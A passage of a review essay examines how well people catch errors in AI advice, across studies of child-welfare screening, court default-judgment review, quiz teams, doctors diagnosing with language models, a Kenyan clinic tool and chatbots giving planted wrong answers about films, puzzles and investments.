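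The fault also produced errors that were unusually easy to catch, because the tool had missed facts that screeners could see by opening the record. A model can also be wrong when all its inputs are correct, because it weights them wrongly or the family is unusual. Nothing in the database would then contradict the score. The study measured errors against the score the tool should have shown, so it can't show how well screeners caught this second kind.

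### A trial of a similar tool in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that summarised the family's history but did not take the new allegation into account. Someone read the allegation aloud before the team looked at the score, and the workers knew what the score left out.

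Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in the family's circumstances.

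The trial shows that advice can improve people's decisions even when they don't follow it closely. It doesn't show how often the teams caught a misleading score, because it measured children's health, not errors in particular scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because the law did not allow the trial to include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

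### Debt claims checked one requirement at a time

Reviewers of court filings have only the documents that the AI has also read, whereas the hotline staff and the Colorado teams had information that the software lacked or had lost. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the creditor, but court staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award.

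They built an assistant that divides the review into seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, a language model picks out relevant passages, and the software discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then uses the remaining passages to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The reviewer can click each passage to see it highlighted on the page.

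In the experiment, law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant saw its recommendations from the start. They worked 26% faster and were more accurate on every requirement.

| Requirement | Unaided reviewers | AI alone | Reviewers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
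| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Reviewers with the assistant beat the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the AI beat unaided reviewers on all seven. This is unusual, because people working with an AI that is better than they are tend to do worse than the AI alone. However, the margins over the AI were small, and Worledge and colleagues did not find them statistically significant.

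The percentages come from 204 case reviews in each group, or 1,428 decisions on single requirements, and work out to roughly 165 errors by unaided reviewers, 105 by the AI alone and 90 by reviewers with the AI. Worledge and colleagues report that assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, so the pass-through rate was below 50%. If assisted reviewers corrected more than half of the AI's 105 errors and still made 90, they must also have replaced at least about 37 correct recommendations with wrong answers. The AI's advice still caused some errors, since on most requirements unaided reviewers did slightly better than assisted reviewers on the cases the AI got wrong.

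The quotations may make it easier to catch the AI's false findings of "Satisfied" than its false findings of "Not Satisfied". If the AI marks the date of last payment as proven, the reviewer can check the quoted line in seconds. If it marks the proof as missing, there is no line to check, and the reviewer has to search the file. For this requirement, assisted reviewers missed one of 32 defective claims and wrongly rejected 23 sound ones, while unaided reviewers missed three and wrongly rejected 42. These results fit the explanation, but a proper test would compare the two kinds of false finding.

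Overall accuracy also doesn't show that assisted reviewers caught more of the discrepancies that matter to debtors. In 18 cases, the creditor's request didn't match the original complaint, which should have reduced the award. Unaided reviewers noticed 11 of these mismatches and assisted reviewers noticed 17, although accuracy on this requirement barely changed.

The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and they used the assistant for one evening. Court staff know the work better but have less than half as much time per case. After months of mostly correct recommendations, they might stop opening the quotations.

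### Quiz teams who answered first

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded people's answers before they saw any advice. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI systems for a game. On the questions relevant here, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer for points. The systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

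The quiz teams were right 43% of the time before seeing advice from two AIs and 82% afterwards. That was better than picking one of the AIs at random, which would have given 59%, or always picking the better one for each question, which would have given 78%. When teams started with a right answer, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of the chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI.

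The 1.7% figure makes the teams' screening look better than it was. It is a share of all 666 cases in which the team was right at first, but in 604 of these at least one AI supported the team's answer. Only the other 62 tested whether a team would keep a right answer that neither AI gave, and teams were misled in eight of those (13%).

Neither figure measures how often teams accepted wrong AI answers, because the 1.7% leaves out cases where the team had no right answer to lose. When teams had no answer or weren't confident in it, which was about half the time, they took an AI's answer in 96% of cases. The AI was right in 73% of those cases, so teams accepted many wrong answers. These errors mostly left them no worse off than if they had worked alone. In a hospital or a court, where the person could have asked a colleague or postponed the decision, accepting a confident wrong answer could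 do more harm than having none.

The question writers also designed the questions so that people and AI would have different weaknesses, which makes it easier for each to correct the other. At work, an AI may fail on the same cases that people find hard.

### Agreement among several AIs

Teams most often changed their answers because the AIs agreed. They switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right.

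Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed counts don't support this. The figure above 10% is the 13% just described, for cases in which neither AI gave the team's right answer. In the 421 cases where a team was right at first and the two AIs agreed, no team switched to a wrong answer. All 11 switches from right to wrong happened when the AIs disagreed. The AIs were probably agreeing on the right answer in most of the 421 cases, so the absence of switches is weak evidence about what happens when they agree on a wrong one.

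Agreement did the clearest harm when an AI repeated the team's mistake. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one, and teams failed to switch to the right answer in 20 of them (65%). In all other cases where an AI could have helped, they failed to switch only 2% of the time.

Agreement between AIs is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose two AIs each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. Several of the tournament's systems shared an underlying model, so a person who counts them as separate opinions gives their agreement too much weight.

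### What might explain the better screening

Four conditions could have helped people catch errors in these settings, but no setting had all four in full.

| Condition | Hotline | Court filings | Quiz teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the AI did not use | Correct records, conversation with the caller | None | Players' own knowledge |
| Advice that people can check piece by piece | No, only a score | Yes, with quotations | Partly, through explanations |
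| A first answer of one's own | Call came first, but no recorded decision | No | Yes |
| Experience with the tool | Up to several years | None | A few hours |

The most plausible explanation for why hotline screeners overrode wrong suggestions is that they had separate evidence, which showed them what the tool had missed. But the law students did fairly well without such evidence, and having it isn't enough, because the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked.

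The court study is the best evidence for giving people advice they can check in pieces, and the quiz results lend some support. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favoured explanations that merely contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, which were weak signs of a correct answer. The court experiment always presented recommendations and quotations together, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed. The hotline tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

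Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may explain why confident quiz teams rarely gave up a right answer, but every team did this, so there is no comparison group. The Italian mammography experiment had a comparison group, and answering first made almost no difference there. Answering first also has a drawback, which appeared when an AI confirmed a quiz team's mistake.

Cheng and Chouldechova partly tested whether experience helps by comparing 11 screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived with 16 who started later and 49 temporary staff. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, but the study found no evidence that experienced screeners compensated better for the fault. The groups were so small that it could have missed a moderate difference. The quiz teams got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27% early on to 75%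 later. Feedback from the points they scored may have helped, but the questions and the AI systems also changed between rounds.

None of these studies varied one condition while holding the others fixed, and the time available for each decision may matter as much as any of those conditions. A hotline screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, while a Kentucky judge decides on bail within a few minutes. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff with four minutes per case still check the quotations.

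## Doctors diagnosing with language models

A language model can produce a list of possible diagnoses for almost any patient, with reasons for each. Doctors can also ask it questions, so the advice they get depends partly on what they ask.

### GPT-4 alone and doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 marked the whole answer.

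Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone (76% against 92%) because they got worse answers from it, not because they rejected good ones. The researchers had refined the prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts. Another proposed explanation is that doctors anchored on a first list of diagnoses, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do if it had to question a patient itself.

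Later trials changed the task or the way doctors worked with the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) addressed the prompting problem by giving doctors a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks, and suggests that benefits may be larger when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration. Its own experiment, in which an AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, also found a sign of over-reliance.

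Newer systems can still mislead doctors who start with the right answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists diagnosed cases before and after seeing an AI's suggestions. The suggestions helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where unaided doctors did worst. But doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI. Doctors are probably also least able to check the AI's suggestions when the disease is rare.

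These trials mostly measured whether doctors did better overall, not how often they caught the model's errors.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in a language model's advice, as in the mammography experiments. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). A random half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, the errors were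 meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases for which both groups got the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points on the other three, and first-choice accuracy by about 37. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

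Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the fall may have come from losing the help of correct advice. An earlier experiment with a different kind of AI gives an idea of how large that part might be. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose hospital patients with acute breathing problems, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3.

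The gap between good and bad advice in that experiment was therefore 14.2 points, and about four-fifths of it came from bad advice making participants do worse than they did alone. If the same proportion held for the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study, most of their fall would be errors caused by the advice. It may not hold, because correct advice from a language model may help more than the standard model did.

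The effect was large even though the doctors had taken 20 hours of training, including practice in doubting AI output, and didn't have to consult the AI. All 44 doctors had taken the training, so the result doesn't show whether it helped; untrained doctors might have done worse.

### AI Consult, a check on the clinician's own notes

Some of the harm may come from showing doctors the AI's suggestion before they form their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly when it came with an explanation from a language model. The Italian mammography experiment found that order made almost no difference, but its AI gave only a rating and a heatmap.

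A tool called AI Consult comments after the clinician has entered their work, whereas the AI usually gives its suggestion first. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses it to check the work of clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a one-year internship and see most patients without a doctor. When an officer types notes, a diagnosis or a prescription into the patient's record and moves to another field, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers comments that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge but can close without changing the decision.

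Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which AI Consult helped. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that can indicate a heart defect. She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She said the child would otherwise have just gone home.

The comment has to arrive after the clinician has formed a judgment but before that judgment becomes awkward to change. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it.

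Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, it ran in the background and displayed nothing. A panel of 108 doctors then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts.

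| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The published figures imply that, in the main period, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These rates depend heavily on who judged the notes. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

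### Coaching and OpenAI's part in the study

In the early weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who couldn't. Penda then began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and managers showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

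Coaching probably contributed to the larger effect in the main period, but the study can't isolate its contribution because Penda's engineers had also made the alerts faster and more reliable, and clinicians had had a month to get used to them. One infant with fever and low oxygen died in that first month after the tool had produced several red alerts, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

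The coaching rewarded clinicians for resolving alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. This makes sense if nearly all alerts are right, but it could also teach clinicians to accept the wrong ones. Clinicians who saw alerts may have learned to avoid some problems before the tool responded, since the share of their visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided red responses.

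That second possibility matters because the doctors on the panel saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could look better even if the patient got the same care. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

OpenAI describes the study as a partnership and says Penda built the tool, which runs on OpenAI's model. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors who judged the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded judges limit how far OpenAI's interests could affect the result, but an evaluation done without OpenAI would be more convincing.

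### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such an evaluation, funded by the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. They added no incentives to use the tool. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop it, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

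The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial found no significant benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

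As in the first study, experts did rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when they came from clinicians with the tool. Better decisions may have made little difference within two weeks because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those must have involved alerts that the panel had rated appropriate, so the main problem was under-reliance. Even if clinicians had accepted all 42 bad alerts, they would have made far fewer mistakes that way than by ignoring good ones.

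The tool can give a wrong red alert, but it can also show a green tick when the clinician has made a mistake. Korom and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where its last response on the treatment was green. When the tool misses a mistake, the clinician's decision stays as it was, so the tool does no extra harm unless the tick makes the clinician less careful. That could happen, since radiologists missed more tumours when software left them unmarked. Neither study tested whether the green tick had this effect.

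### Pooling diagnoses that doctors and AI make separately

Another way to use both opinions is to collect them separately and combine them with a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had submitted for 2,133 written cases on an online training platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses, which the doctors never saw.

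The formula gives a diagnosis one point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It weights the points by how accurate the list's source has been on other cases, then adds up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose a doctor lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, while a model lists pneumonia first and asthma second. With equal weights, pneumonia ranks first with 1.5 points, followed by the clot with 1 and asthma with 0.5.

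Adding one doctor's diagnoses improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. This worked because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, so the points for wrong answers were split between different diagnoses, while the points for correct answers added up.

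Their errors weren't fully independent, though. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, so they did worse than usual on the ones a model missed. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

### Why the gain shrinks after the doctor sees the AI's answer

A simplified example with yes/no diagnoses shows how pooled decisions change when doctors see the AI's answer first. Suppose two doctors and an AI are each right on 80% of 1,000 cases, their errors are independent, and the majority decides.

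The AI is right on 800 cases. On those, the majority is right unless both doctors are wrong, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the majority gets 768 right. On the other 200 cases, both doctors have to be right for the majority to be right, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), or in 128 cases. In total, the majority is right on 896 cases, compared with 800 for the AI or either doctor alone.

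Now suppose each doctor sees the AI's answer and adopts it half the time when it contradicts their own. Each doctor is then right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their individual accuracy is still 80% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), so an audit of each doctor's results would not reveal a problem.

| Correct majority decisions | Doctors answer separately | Doctors see the AI's answer first |
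|---|---|---|
| 800 cases where the AI is right | 768 | 792 |
| 200 cases where the AI is wrong | 128 | 32 |
| All 1,000 cases | 896 | 824 |

The gain from pooling falls from 96 cases to 24, and the pass-through rate rises from 36% to 84%. The AI's error can now get up to three votes, because each doctor who adopts it repeats it as if it were a separate opinion. If the doctors always adopted the AI's answer, the gain would disappear.

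The example assumes that doctors can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Doctors who could would lose less, and might even do better than the separate vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements using ten existing datasets, four of them medical. In its version of separate judgment, one person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

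But the improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, not from catching more of its errors. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who answered first and then saw correct advice switched to it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Across all cases the AI got wrong, separate voting was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone.

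This is the opposite of the example's result, for two reasons. People in these datasets who had already answered accepted wrong advice much less than half the time. Their errors also overlapped with the AI's, so a second person often made the same mistake as the AI on a hard case. Separate voting did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Giving advice after the doctor's own diagnosis could still be better in a hospital where missing one of the AI's errors does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer. It also avoids paying for a second doctor, whom the voting scheme needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

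## Ordinary people given wrong answers by a chatbot

Doctors can check an AI's diagnosis against their training and their own examination of the patient. People at home often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they have less to check the chatbot's answer against. They can still say that they don't know. Most experiments on AI advice require participants to answer every case, so they can't show whether advice makes people less willing to say they don't know.

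### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". Some, chosen at random, could also get an answer from an AI.

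The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, because a model trained mainly on text tends to invent them. In the first experiment, participants queried the model live. In the other four, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. For example, one question was about a character's pet, which is a cat. The recorded answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

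Participants in the first experiment (Study 1a) said they didn't know the answer to 36% of questions without AI, but only 6% when AI was available. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers (Study 1b). This time, participants said they didn't know on 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

The design depends on the AI being wrong. It is sensible to accept advice from a system that is usually right, despite its occasional errors, so an experiment with a good AI can't easily separate deference from sensible reliance. In this experiment the advice was nearly always bad, so its quality can't explain why people with AI answered more questions.

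The next three experiments also scored the answers, and offered half the participants money for accuracy.

| Experiment | Right, without AI | Right, with AI | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no bonus | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, bonus | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no bonus | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, bonus | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
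| Study 4, no bonus | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, bonus | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

The remaining answers were wrong. In Study 2 without a bonus, wrong answers therefore rose from 55% of questions to 89%. About half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and half from people who would have been right. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

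Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers were acceptable under the scoring rules, so someone who copied it every time would be right on about 11% of questions. Participants who had AI and no bonus scored close to that, at 7% to 11%. This suggests that they copied the AI's answers very often, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from total scores, not a count of copied answers.

### What participants could have known

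Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants didn't know that. They never learned which model they were using, and many had probably used chatbots that answer film questions well. Hullman and colleagues' objection therefore applies here too, since accepting the answer may have been sensible given what people knew.

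The researchers' check of stronger models supports this reading. In July 2026 they asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. All three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but were usually right on the others. If people had used one of these models and accepted its answers just as readily, most would have scored higher.

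The results can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions and the model to produce wrong answers. They say they weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They also haven't tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right. The drop may well be similar, since a correct answer about an obscure film looks much like an invented one, and people who can't tell them apart have no reason to treat them differently.

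People without AI said they didn't know on 44% of questions in Study 1b but only 17% in Study 2, where they had to rate their confidence after each answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a rating encouraged guessing. The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, but its size depends on how freely people admit ignorance without AI.

### Paying people to be right

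Participants in the bonus groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". At those rates, a person should answer only if they think they are more likely than not to be right.

The researchers had predicted that a bonus would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that having AI would weaken this effect. But the bonus had a similarly small effect with and without AI in all three experiments. Among people with AI, "I don't know" answers rose by about 6 percentage points in Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, and hardly at all in Study 2, where participants read about the bonus only once.

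The confidence ratings may explain why the bonus had so little effect. In Study 2, people with both AI and a bonus rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If they believed their own ratings, they would have expected to profit from answering. The bonus gave them a reason to avoid wrong answers, but no information that the AI's answers were wrong.

In Study 4, the published rates imply that participants with AI and a bonus lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for those without AI. Someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

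The bonus raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 points. People offered the bonus asked for advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. That can't fully explain the improvement, because in Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question and accuracy still doubled, from 7% to 14%. People offered the bonus must have rejected more of the answers they saw. They may have thought harder or searched for the answer elsewhere, but the researchers didn't record whether they did.

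Study 4 also shows that the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult an AI. With no bonus, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when the advice appeared unasked. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so people can similarly receive a confident AI answer they didn't ask for.

If a bonus for accuracy makes people consult the AI less, they also miss its correct answers. That loss was barely visible in this study because the AI gave so few correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues note that their stakes were modest and that larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have a stronger effect.

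### Puzzles with an assistant that was secretly wrong half the time

Experiments give a fairer picture of both the benefit and the harm of AI when the AI is right on some questions and wrong on others. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments with 1,372 people. They used puzzles that tempt people towards a particular wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

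In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory. About two-thirds could chat with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
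| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice therefore raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points. This figure covers every puzzle on which the AI would have been wrong, including those where the participant never opened the chat. Participants consulted the AI on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the damage because the assistant gave the same wrong answer that people tend to give on their own. The people who opened the chat may also have been those who found the puzzle hard. The 14-point difference avoids both problems because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

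Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, much like deference. The results fit that description but don't prove it. Participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so some of them were checking. The AI's explanations may also have persuaded people who did think about the puzzle.

The assistant helped only slightly on average because it was wrong about half the time. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. They were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest, so they had no warning about which answers were bad.

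The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for each right answer and feedback on each puzzle. Both changed how well people did, but a wrong AI lowered accuracy in every condition. The third experiment is an important test because the feedback showed people that the assistant makes mistakes, which people in the film experiments had no evidence of. The feedback helped but didn't solve the problem, since people can know that an assistant is sometimes wrong without knowing whether it is wrong on the current puzzle.

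Seeing an AI make errors also had a limited effect on how much people would pay to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept failing at the rate people had seen, that chance would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Its value would fall by 20 cents across the groups, but average bids fell by only 6.

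The bids were also below the tool's value in all three groups, and furthest below it in the group that saw the best performance. Participants may have under-relied on the tool, or they may have doubted they could write a good instruction for the AI. The difficulty of the diagrams on which the AI failed made no significant difference.

### Distrust does not reliably protect people

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who dislike or distrust AI resist its advice. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. Real money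 depended on the result.

Participants changed their investments about as much after advice from an AI as after advice from a person. In one experiment, Musso and Kappes found that participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced those who trusted AI more. The psychologists suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a specific piece of advice.

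Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two experiments in *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice*, one in which 138 people played 32 rounds and another in which 578 people played 26. The experiments didn't test whether the AI's recommendations were good, so they measure influence, not over-reliance. Whether the result is worrying depends on the quality of the advice. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* treats aversion to AI as something that may keep people from getting help they need, since they often judge investments poorly. But if disliking AI doesn't stop people from using its good advice, it probably won't stop them from using its bad advice either.

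*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows the harm more directly, because participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling participants that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice didn't reduce the chatbot's influence.

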